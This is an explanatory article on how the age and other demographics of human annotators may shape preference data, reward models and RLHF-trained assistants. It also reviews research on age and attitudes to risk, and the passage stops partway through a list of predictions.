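# How the age and other demographics of annotators shape preference data and reward models

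## From a person's judgement to a reward model's score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays people, called annotators or raters, to compare responses to the same prompt. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to their choices and trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

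Annotators differ in age, sex, nationality, income, politics and other respects. If a pool of mostly young annotators likes bolder financial advice than the public does, an assistant trained on their choices may give bolder advice to users of every age. Whether that happens, and how strongly, depends on how the annotators' judgements are converted into the reward model's scores.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with a September 2026 edition, describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training covers style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Language models now supply some of the preference data. In academic tests, these synthetic labels do about as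 well as human ones, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### One prompt, step by step

An annotator might see this invented prompt, which has no checkable answer: "I have $20,000 in savings. Should I put all of it into one company's shares?" Response A advises against it, because one bad year at the company could destroy most of the money, and suggests a broad fund and a cash reserve. Response B says the plan is risky but reasonable for someone who has studied the company and can wait ten years. Neither contains a factual error. The annotator reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice (prompt, chosen response, rejected response) is a preference label.

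Before anyone can compare responses, the developer needs a model that writes usable ones. A base model, which has only been pretrained on large amounts of text, tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI solved this problem for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the base model GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one person's view of one prompt can enter the data 36 times.

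In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the worse one. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference on the savings question would have counted as much as a moderate one.

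The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt and one response, it outputs a score for that response. Training adjusts the model until it tends to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones, without using target scores for individual responses.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

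The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and A has a 69% chance of being preferred.

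Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the choices that annotators actually made were most probable. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood, a sum over all labels in the dataset,

ℓ = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) ]

If the annotator chose A, the savings label adds log 0.69 = −0.37 to this sum. If the annotator chose B, it adds log 0.31 = −1.17, and training will shift the scores to reduce that loss. A choice that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a choice that agrees with them. If 100 annotators compared this pair and 69 preferred A, the best-fitting gap in scores would be the log odds of preferring A in that group, log(69/31), which is again 0.8.

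Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

The formula includes a prompt, two responses and their scores, but no term for the annotator. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that every annotator's choices come from the same preference mechanism. A vote of 69 to 31 for A therefore looks the same whether everyone mildly prefers A or a large, cautious group prefers A and a smaller, bolder group prefers B.

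Researchers have long known that annotators choose differently, but they usually treat the difference as unreliability. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, allowed for raters making mistakes at a constant rate. Other work multiplies the gap in scores between two answers by a reliability factor for each annotator. A positive factor can change the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher. If the scores favour cautious answers, an annotator who always prefers the bold answer after careful thought would therefore be modelled as careless. Liu and colleagues review models that include annotators' backgrounds, but these depart from the standard formula.

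### From scores to a trained model

In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Annotators take no part in this step; Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Training maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. The penalty is there to keep the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

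This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on. At the optimum, the probability of a response equals its starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the savings question, this multiplies the odds of writing A over B by exp(0.8/β). With β = 1 that is a factor of 2.2, close to the odds in the pool's vote. With β = 0.1 it is a factor of nearly 3,000, and a model that began with even odds would give response A practically every time, although 31 annotators in 100 preferred B. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the factor is a rough upper estimate, but a moderate majority in the labels can still lead the model to produce the majority's choice almost every time.

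Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score with β times the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before this training. The formula therefore still has no term for the annotator.

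### Where an annotator's characteristics can enter

The process starts with recruiting annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They selected them partly by how well they recognized sensitive content and partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, which favours people who judge as the researchers do. Bai and colleagues looked for crowdworkers who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. Roughly 20 of their workers produced about 80% of the data. With so few people, a pool's typical age depends heavily on who happened to sign up and stay.

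The prompts also come from particular groups of people. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own, so the same people chose both the questions and the preferred answers. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers testing its models. The company had admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. If few people in such a group ask about drawing down a pension, the reward model has to extrapolate from their other questions.

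A person's attitude to risk could also affect the judgement itself, the choice between A and B. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels rest on value judgements, which the contractors' identity, beliefs and personal history may affect. Instructions compete with this influence. The InstructGPT contractors worked from detailed written guidance, while Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and its developers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They did not test this, but it suggests how a bias in the labels can reach the model. In this case the bias would have come from the instructions, whoever the contractors were.

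Pooling the labels hides most of the differences between the people who gave them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, to save money. Nobody can tell from such data whether a surprising choice was a mistake, a personal taste or the common view of a group with few members in the pool. Where groups disagree, the fitted score moves towards the view of the group that supplied more labels.

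Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had overfit to the contractors who labeled the training data. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models generalize to new individuals, but it is much weaker evidence that they generalize to other demographic groups, because all five groups came through the same hiring process and the people left out were much like those in the training pool.

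Optimization is the last stage at which annotators' demographics can have an effect, through the amplification described above. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted crowdworkers' choices well on data like the training set. They concluded that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate if the crowdworkers represented those users well. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the crowdworkers' preferences on every prompt, whether or not they represent the users. Bai and colleagues also found that high scores were less reliable, and training moves the model's responses toward high scores.

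None of this establishes that any particular characteristic makes a difference. Lambert still lists who does the labelling, and whether a lack of diversity measurably affects the model, among the field's open questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with opinion surveys and found that the models matched some demographic groups consistently better than others. That pattern could come from the base model's pretraining text as easily as from the annotators.

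### Age, generation and date

"Young annotators prefer B" can mean several things. An age effect is a difference caused by growing older. For example, people may become more careful with money as retirement approaches. A cohort effect comes from the generation a person was born into and lasts for life. A period effect comes from the time of measurement and affects people of all ages, as when a market crash makes everyone warier for a few years.

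A single survey cannot separate the effects of age, birth year and the period in which people answer. Suppose a 2026 survey finds that 25-year-olds choose the less cautious response more often than 65-year-olds do. People may grow more cautious as they age, or those born around 1961 may already have been cautious at 25. The data fit both explanations equally well, because within one survey a person's birth year is 2026 minus their age. The survey also can't reveal any period effect, since everyone answered in the same year.

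Repeating the survey helps only to a limited extent, because age always equals year of measurement minus year of birth. If researchers follow the 2001 generation into middle age, its members' age and the calendar year will rise together. Adding any amount to the yearly trend for age, adding the same amount to the trend for year of birth, and subtracting it from the trend for year of measurement leaves every prediction unchanged. To choose between these sets of trends, researchers have to assume something from outside the data, for instance that one of the trends is zero.

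This is a practical problem for preference data. A pool of 25-year-olds recruited in 2026 belongs to a different generation from one recruited in 2010, whose members were born around 1985 and are now about 41. A 2010 study of young adults is a fair guide to young annotators today if the difference between young and old is an age effect. If it is a cohort effect, the study describes today's 41-year-olds and may be a poor guide to anyone younger. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers like to reuse public collections of labels, and an old collection records one generation's choices as they stood in one particular year.

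### How large is a difference?

Studies of age use many different scales, from questionnaire points to money staked in a lottery. To compare them, researchers often convert the results into a standardized difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals within a group). If two age groups differ by d = 0.3 in their willingness to take risks, and both follow bell curves of equal width, a random member of the more willing group will score higher than a random member of the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

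## Who the annotators are and how old they are

Developers have published the ages of very few annotator pools, and several of the figures date from 2022 and 2023. These pools are younger than the adult population. The figures describe each pool as a whole, so they can't show whether older annotators chose differently from younger ones. To study this, researchers mostly use PRISM, a public dataset that links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

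### The published ages

Ouyang and colleagues sent the InstructGPT contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 answered. Five were aged 18 to 24, nine were 25 to 34, two were 35 to 44, two were 45 to 54, and one was 55 to 64. That means 74% of respondents were under 35. The share among all the contractors could be anywhere from about 35% to about 88%, depending on the ages of those who did not answer.

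In the 2020 United States census, about 30% of adults were under 35 and about 22% were 65 or over.

| Group | People who gave their age | Under 35 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors (2022) | 19 | 74% | 0% |
| PRISM participants (2023) | 1,499 | 50% | 7% |
| Adults in the United States (2020 census) | – | about 30% | about 22% |

A random sample of 19 American adults has only about a 1% chance of including nobody aged 65 or over. But only 17% of the contractors who gave a nationality were American. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and both countries have much younger populations than the United States. Part of the age gap therefore reflects where OpenAI's suppliers found workers, rather than a preference for young people within any one country. The contractors who judged the answers still differed in age from the American customers who read them.

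Anthropic's crowdworkers of 2022 are easier to compare with the general population because all of them lived in the United States. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about their training data, reports that about 80% were 45 or younger, compared with just under half of American adults. More than 70% had a university degree. A few workers produced most of this dataset, so their ages matter far more than the average for all workers and could be quite different from it.

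Volunteers can be even younger. Online volunteers wrote and rated OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset released in 2023. In a survey, contributors reported a median age of 26, and about nine in ten were men.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score generated images, using people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Of the annotators, 88.95% were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, 38.65%, was between 21 and 30. Nine to 19 people judged each pair, so a panel of nine would include on average no more than one person over 40. These ages describe only some of the people behind the data, because more than half of the 1.5 million training pairs came from older datasets and from choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney.

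Ma and colleagues regard the age profile as an advantage. They argue that young annotators know current language and fashion, and that the data should capture the tastes of fashion-conscious consumers. That aim is reasonable for a product with such customers, but they also present the model as a general measure of image quality, for which it is less reasonable.

### Why pools skew young

*Position* (2024) applies lessons from survey methodology to training data, treating labelling as a kind of survey. A survey researcher would ask whom the recruiters could reach, who accepted the work and who passed the screening. Younger people may be more likely to get through each of these stages, but there is little evidence on how much each stage adds to their share of annotators.

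Recruiters mostly find annotators through online platforms. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Anthropic used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later Upwork. PRISM's participants came from Prolific, which recruits people for paid research studies. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their sample to active internet users who picked the task for its hourly pay.

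PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. A student or a freelancer between jobs is more likely to accept that than someone in mid-career with a full-time salary. Pay explains the shortage of retired people less well, since many of them also have free time and modest incomes. PRISM also required fluent English, which could make the annotators younger, because in countries where English only recently became a standard school subject, fluent speakers tend to be young.

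Screening tests can select for age without asking about it. OpenAI looked for candidates who agreed with its researchers roughly 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 image pairs and admitted only annotators who matched the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs. If taste varies with age, such tests may favour candidates close in age to the people who set them. Developers could check this by comparing pass rates by age, but they would need to ask unsuccessful candidates their age.

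An employer may also be unable to correct the imbalance directly. Ouyang and colleagues write that they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria for legal reasons. Instead, they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and used the answers to assemble a team with broad coverage. This may help with slurs that only some communities recognize, but it does little to ensure that the pool includes older people.

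Developers that want expert judgement may end up with older annotators. A company that hires practising doctors to compare medical answers excludes nearly everyone under 25, and one that hires senior engineers excludes more young people. The effect could be large where specialists have replaced general crowdworkers, but none of the developers that Chalkidis covers reports ages for a specialist pool.

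### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Of these, 1,396 then talked with some of 21 models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, offering two answers at every turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

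A researcher can turn the scores into preference labels by treating the higher-rated of two answers as the preferred one. Comparing scores between people is riskier, because one person may give a 70 to an answer they like as much as someone else likes an answer they gave a 90. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so personal differences could influence their ratings more than they could under InstructGPT's detailed instructions.

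Participants also chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues asked for two conversations about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial in their community or country. This makes the conversations more natural but makes age groups harder to compare. If older participants asked more often about health and younger ones about finding a job, the older group might give cautious answers higher scores because caution suits medical questions. Kirk and colleagues found that some background characteristics did predict which topics people raised, although participants of many backgrounds contributed to every topic. The models' answers varied too, so two participants seldom rated the same text.

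The age distribution is broader than in the commercial pools, but half of the participants were still under 35:

| Age | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 297 | 19.8% |
| 25–34 | 454 | 30.3% |
| 35–44 | 237 | 15.8% |
| 45–54 | 208 | 13.9% |
| 55–64 | 197 | 13.1% |
| 65 or over | 106 | 7.1% |

The sampling plan explains much of this. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies and balanced them by gender where they could, so the ages of those participants depended on who was available on Prolific.

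Even the two census samples probably contained too few older people. Each had a quota of at least 300 people, so if all 106 participants aged 65 or over had belonged to these samples, they would have made up at most 18% of the two combined. That is below their 22% share of American adults. Kirk and colleagues noticed some mismatch with the census and partly corrected for it afterwards. Quotas can make a pool much older, but they depend on how many older people are available on the platform.

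106 people is a small group for studying age. At the average rate, they would have contributed about 570 conversations, and dividing those by country or topic soon leaves only a handful in each group. HUMAINE, a later dataset of people's judgements of models, stratified its sample by age.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents date from 2022 to August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. One of his ten questions was how each developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. He found demographic figures for only two projects, InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, both from before the release of ChatGPT.

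The other documents give much less detail. Google wrote that it considered diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" for the first Gemini models, but it gave no numbers and did not make clear whether these initiatives included preference labeling. Meta described the grammar, reading comprehension and writing tests for Llama 2 annotators, but not the number of annotators or their backgrounds. The documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several platforms that manage data workers for Anthropic. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject for Gemma or Qwen. He observes that newer reports focus on benchmark results and new capabilities, and include less about the people who produce the data than the early papers did.

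The early figures are a poor guide to current annotators, because a developer's pool can change greatly within two years. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the labelers varied in age and nationality but were more likely to be White and American. By the time of InstructGPT, 53% of the contractors who answered the survey identified as Southeast Asian. Nothing suggests that the pools of 2026 resemble either of these. Today's annotators could be older, if specialists now do much of the work, or just as young.

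### How much of the feedback still comes from people

Annotators' ages will matter less if models take over the judging. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does some of the annotators' work. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to produce or choose better responses, and the resulting comparisons train the assistant much as human labels would.

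Chalkidis concludes that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data, but the share cannot be calculated from their documents. Meta reported about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. It gave no count for Llama 3, but said that "most of our training data is model-generated". This does not distinguish model-written responses from model-made judgements, and Meta still had human annotators rank responses and edit the best ones. Anthropic presented its constitution as a source of explicit values, in contrast to the implicit values in human feedback, but reports in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that data workers still select preferred outputs.

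How much annotators' age can matter depends on which questions people still judge, as well as on the share of labels they provide. OpenAI added synthetic comparisons to GPT-4's reward-model data to reduce one type of error, in which a model adds facts missing from a text it has been given. An annotator's age should make little difference in comparisons of that kind. If models take over the comparisons that can be checked and people keep those that depend on taste or values, human labels could become a small minority of the data and still determine how an assistant answers a question about risky investments.

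Machine-made labels can also pass on human preferences. For Qwen 2, Alibaba had a reward model, rather than people, pick the best and worst of several responses, and used these pairs for further training with DPO. If the reward model had learned from young annotators, its choices would repeat their preferences on prompts they never saw. A written constitution avoids this route, but people have to write it, and others may influence its contents. Claude 3's constitution gained a principle on respect for disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from a study in which Anthropic's collaborators asked members of the public what they wanted from an AI system. The ages of the participants in such a study may also matter, as may the ages of the employees who decide which of their suggestions to adopt.

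## Age and attitudes to risk

In large surveys in several countries, older people describe themselves as less willing to take risks than younger people do. When researchers have people gamble for money instead, the difference between age groups is usually small or absent. Psychologists call the first measure stated risk preference and the second revealed risk preference. How young annotators will judge the savings question depends partly on whether their choices are more like stated or revealed preferences.

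### Surveys

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year, and in some years it has asked them to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 121,000 of these answers from 2004 to 2011, along with about 35,000 sets of answers from a Dutch panel from 1993 to 2011. The Dutch questions were specifically about money. Respondents said how strongly they agreed with six statements, such as that they wanted to be certain their investments were safe.

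In the Netherlands and Germany, willingness to take risks fell steadily from early adulthood until about 65, and more slowly after that. The decline was 0.024 standard deviations per year of age in the Netherlands and 0.022 in Germany. That is about 0.23 standard deviations over ten years, roughly half the difference between men and women, and about 0.9 over the 40 years from 25 to 65. If generations did not otherwise differ, a random 25-year-old would score higher than a random 65-year-old about 74% of the time.

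Dohmen and colleagues ran a second analysis, using only changes within the same person, to check whether the pattern was just a difference between generations. Cohort effects cannot produce such changes because a person's birth year is fixed. More than 11,000 Germans had answered in all six survey waves, over eight years. People still became less willing to take risks as they aged, at a similar rate to that in the first analysis in Germany and at a slower rate in the Netherlands.

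A period effect could still have contributed to the decline. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that the date affects risk attitudes only through the state of the economy, measured by GDP growth. If the Germans and the Dutch had steadily grown more cautious for some other reason, that change would appear in the results as an effect of ageing. The decline remained clear when unemployment or stock market returns replaced GDP growth. Two other statistical methods also gave a decline, although a gentler one in Germany.

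For a developer hiring annotators this year, the size of the gap between today's 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds matters more than its cause. The unadjusted averages in both panels fall with age in a nearly straight line.

In *Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span*, Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016) followed the German panel for longer. According to DocCheck, a German medical news site, they had answers from 44,076 people aged 18 to 85, some of whom had rated their willingness to take risks up to nine times. Older people reported less risk-taking in many areas of life.

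The Global Preference Survey extends the finding to 76 countries. According to Guenther, Galizzi and Sanders's summary in *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), older people among its 80,000 participants were substantially less tolerant of risk on a measure that combined the German question with a series of lottery choices. Their own study of 1,254 people in the United Kingdom, conducted during the first lockdown of 2020, used two paid tasks and two questionnaires, and risk tolerance also fell with age. The worldwide average doesn't show how steep the decline is in any one country, which matters for a pool recruited in several countries, as InstructGPT's was.

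### Two ways of measuring choices

In a simple lottery task, a participant chooses between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. Suppose the gamble is a coin toss for $100 or nothing, which is worth $50 on average. The experimenter offers a guaranteed $10 instead, then $20, then $30 and so on. Nearly everyone chooses the coin toss at first and switches to the guaranteed money as the amount rises. Someone who switches at $30 gives up $20 on average for certainty and counts as risk-averse. Someone who still prefers the coin toss to a guaranteed $60 counts as risk-seeking. In a paid version, the experimenter carries out one of the choices at random at the end, so participants have a reason to choose what they actually prefer.

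The balloon task (its full name is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task) hides the odds:

1. The participant sees a balloon on a screen and presses a button to pump it up.
2. Each pump adds a small sum, say five cents, to a temporary account, but also makes the balloon more likely to burst.
3. The participant can stop at any time and keep the money. If the balloon bursts first, the money for that balloon is lost.
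4. A new balloon appears, and the participant can use what happened to the earlier ones to decide how far to go.

The score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Burst balloons are excluded because a burst cuts the count short. More pumps count as more risk-taking. Participants can often earn more by pumping further than they did at first, so they tend to take more risks as they learn from experience.

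### What the choices show

*Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu et al., 2023) combined 193 results from tasks about money, with 39,832 participants. The correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.02). For two age groups of equal size, this corresponds to d = 0.04, which means a randomly chosen younger person would take more risk than a randomly chosen older one about 51% of the time. The accumulated evidence showed no overall age difference at any point when studies were added by year of publication.

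The one exception was choices between possible gains, in which older people took slightly less risk (r = −0.06, or about 53% in the same comparison). Bagaïni and colleagues treated correlations below 0.1 as too small to matter in practice. The overall correlation was clearly below that limit, but the one for gains could have been slightly above it. Whether participants played for real or imaginary money made no significant difference.

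An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different tasks, as an earlier meta-analysis suggested. *Age differences in risky choice* (Mata, Josef and colleagues, 2011) covered 29 comparisons between adults aged roughly 18 to 35 and adults aged roughly 65 to 85, with 4,093 participants in all. The table gives standardized differences, where a positive number means the older group took more risk.

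| Task | Odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cards from good and bad decks (Iowa Gambling Task) | Learned | 0.28 |
| Dividing money between two stocks and a bond | Learned | 0.46 |
| Balloon task | Learned | −0.38 |
| Certain payment or gamble | Stated | −0.03 |
| Blackjack | Follow from the rules | −0.07 |
| Betting on which coloured box hides a token | Visible | 0.47 |

Mata and colleagues explain the first and third rows by slower learning. In the card task, two of the decks look attractive at first but lose money in the long run, so a participant has to learn to avoid them. Someone who learns slowly keeps choosing the bad decks and looks reckless. In the balloon task, the same person keeps stopping early and looks timid. Both results would then be due to a difference in learning and would be weak evidence about anyone's attitude to risk.

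Several rows are based on very little data. The balloon result comes from two studies with a total of 196 participants. By the usual formula, a sample that size leaves a margin of error of almost ±0.3, far wider than the one Mata and colleagues report. The betting result also comes from two studies. Learning cannot explain it, because participants could see the odds.

With many more studies, Bagaïni and colleagues found no significant difference between tasks with stated odds and tasks with learned odds. They take this as evidence against a strong role for learning. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the average across learning tasks would also be close to zero if older people took more risk in some and less in others.

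### The same people on several measures

Most studies use either questionnaires or tasks, so the two kinds of study could get different results because different people took part. In *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control*, Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024) gave many measures to the same 148 people aged 16 to 81. Participants filled in questionnaires, played the balloon task, chose among gambles with possible gains and losses, and decided between smaller payments now and larger ones later. They also gave saliva samples and had brain scans. Up to three acquaintances described each participant.

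An age effect can depend on what else a researcher adjusts for. Tisdall and colleagues therefore used multiverse analysis, testing all 32 combinations of adjusting for or leaving out gender, education, numeracy, working memory and testosterone. They did this for each of 15 outcomes, giving 480 models. Older people scored significantly lower on risk-taking, impulsivity or a related measure in 57% of the models, and significantly higher in 4%. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of outcomes, eight of which came from questionnaires.

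Self-reports showed less risk-taking, less impulsivity and more self-control at older ages, regardless of the statistical adjustments. Acquaintances' reports mostly agreed. For the gambles, the age effect was close to zero in every model. In the balloon task, older people took more risk in about half the models, the opposite of what Mata and colleagues had found, and the other half showed no clear effect. Most of the models that showed an effect did not adjust for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

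People may call themselves cautious on questionnaires because they think someone their age should be. Acquaintances' ratings help address this objection, since an exploratory analysis suggested that acquaintances drew on knowledge of the individual beyond age and other demographics. However, acquaintances may share some of the same stereotypes, and they may have heard the participants describe themselves as cautious.

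Wood, Black and Gilpin (2016), in *The Effects of Age, Priming, and Working Memory on Decision-Making*, found an even sharper contrast, with older adults reporting more cautious attitudes than younger adults but making riskier bets. Participants bet on 18 throws of a die. A bet on a single number had a one-in-six chance of winning $1,000 in game money, while a bet on four numbers had a two-in-three chance of winning $100. Anyone who kept making the risky bets would lose money over the game. The age difference in betting was no longer significant after adjustment for working memory. Some of the older players may not have worked out the odds, which the instructions did not state.

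Errors can also make cautious people appear risk-seeking. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that in most tasks, a person who chose at random would count as risk-seeking. If older participants make more errors, this could cancel out a real preference for caution. People's results on behavioural tasks were also much less stable over time than their answers to questionnaires in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures*, which covers 358 measures. Such noise weakens correlations with age.

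Some evidence suggests that risk-taking in tasks does decline with age when the sample represents the whole population. Dohmen and colleagues report that a paid lottery with a representative sample of Germans gave an age pattern similar to that from the survey question. Josef and colleagues found similar patterns in tasks and self-reports, although an individual's answers only weakly predicted their behaviour in the tasks. Older people who volunteer for laboratory studies may be healthier, better educated or more adventurous than others of their age. Bagaïni and colleagues could not test this because many studies did not report details such as education.

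### Money, health and social life

A person can be bold with money and careful about their health, so many researchers use the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, which asks people how likely they would be to take risks in ethics, gambling, investment, health and safety, recreation and social life. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* describes a later analysis of the scale that found a general tendency to take risks alongside separate tendencies for each area. If people become less willing to take risks in general, this should therefore affect many kinds of decision, though not equally.

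The best evidence on age and attitudes to risk is about money. The Dutch statements were all about investments or borrowing, and older people agreed more with the cautious ones. The effect of age is far smaller in experiments about money.

Older people also report taking fewer everyday and social risks. Law, Yoshino and colleagues (2022), in *Younger adults tolerate more relational risks in everyday life*, asked 2,984 Japanese adults aged 20 to 59 how often they did ten mildly risky things, such as cycling at night without lights, dashing for a train's closing doors or breaking a promise. The answers fell into two groups, personal risks and risks to relationships, and each additional year of age was associated with taking about 2% fewer of both. Older and younger people rated the ten behaviours as about equally risky overall, but believing that a behaviour could damage a relationship deterred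 older people more. The survey took place at one time, so the differences could reflect generation rather than ageing.

The relationship between age and risk-taking is less clear for health. *Age differences in the effect of framing on risky choice* (Best and Charness, 2015) combined the results of experiments in which people chose between a certain and a risky option. According to Bagaïni and colleagues, the combined results showed no overall age effect, but age differences depended on whether the choice was about health or money. A general questionnaire about willingness to take risks may therefore be a poor guide to how older annotators judge medical advice.

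### Why willingness might fall with age

Several theories predict that people take fewer risks as they age, but most conflict with at least some of the evidence. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, older people expect a shorter future, so they care more about the present and about other people, and less about distant rewards. Researchers have used this to predict that risk-taking declines with age. But the theory also predicts that older people will be less willing to wait for a larger payment, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that they were very slightly more willing (r = −0.04 between age and impatience). When Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for how often people in one of the German surveys thought about the next one, five and ten years, the decline in risk-taking was virtually unchanged.

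Income and wealth could also contribute to the decline, but adjusting for income and education barely changed it in either country. They could matter because people who already have savings and a career have less reason to gamble for more, while those living on a pension may have no way to recover a loss.

Other explanations are biological. Evolutionary theories link risk-taking to competition for partners, which is most intense among young men. Another explanation is that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, becomes less active with age, making rewards less attractive. This could explain why the small effect in experiments appears for gains, but it also predicts a general decline in risk-taking for money, which the experiments do not show. In the study by Tisdall and colleagues, testosterone varied with self-reported risk-taking but did not account for the age pattern.

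Slower learning and weaker working memory explain some differences between tasks. They explain the survey results less convincingly, because people can say how willing they are to take risks without having to learn or calculate anything. Pachur (2017) observed that few studies had separated the quality of older people's decisions from their aversion to risk.

### What this predicts for preference labels

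Comparing two written answers is more like filling in a questionnaire than doing the balloon task, in that annotators don't have to learn hidden odds and the answers usually describe risks in words. If age affects these comparisons as it affects questionnaire responses, older annotators should choose the more cautious answer more often than younger ones. On the savings question, they should be more likely to prefer response A, which recommends a broad fund and a cash reserve.

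The surveys suggest that a pool with an average age of 30 would be roughly 0.4 standard deviations more willing to take risks than the German panel, whose average age was 48, if its members were typical of their age. However, Dohmen and colleagues cite evidence that risk-tolerant people are more often self-employed, so a pool of freelancers could be more willing to take risks than other people of the same age.

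A gap in attitudes will produce a smaller gap in choices. Dohmen and colleagues calculate that a ten-year rise in a society's median age would, through risk attitudes alone, reduce investment in stocks by about 0.7 percentage points, from 34.1% to 33.4%. On the same basis, the gap between the pool and the German panel would change stock investment by a little over one point. Owning stocks also depends on having money to invest, so attitudes may have more influence on a simple choice between two answers. Still, the calculation gives reason to doubt that a young pool would reverse the majority on most questions.

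The prediction applies only when the two answers differ in how much risk they recommend or permit, and its strength depends on the subject:

- **Investments.** Older annotators should favour diversification, insurance and cash, and younger ones should be more open to a gamble with a large possible gain. This prediction has the most direct support.
- **Dangerous hobbies.** If a user asks how to start climbing without ropes, older annotators should more often prefer an answer that discourages it to one that offers a training plan. General willingness to take risks points this way, as do the everyday risks that Law and colleagues studied.
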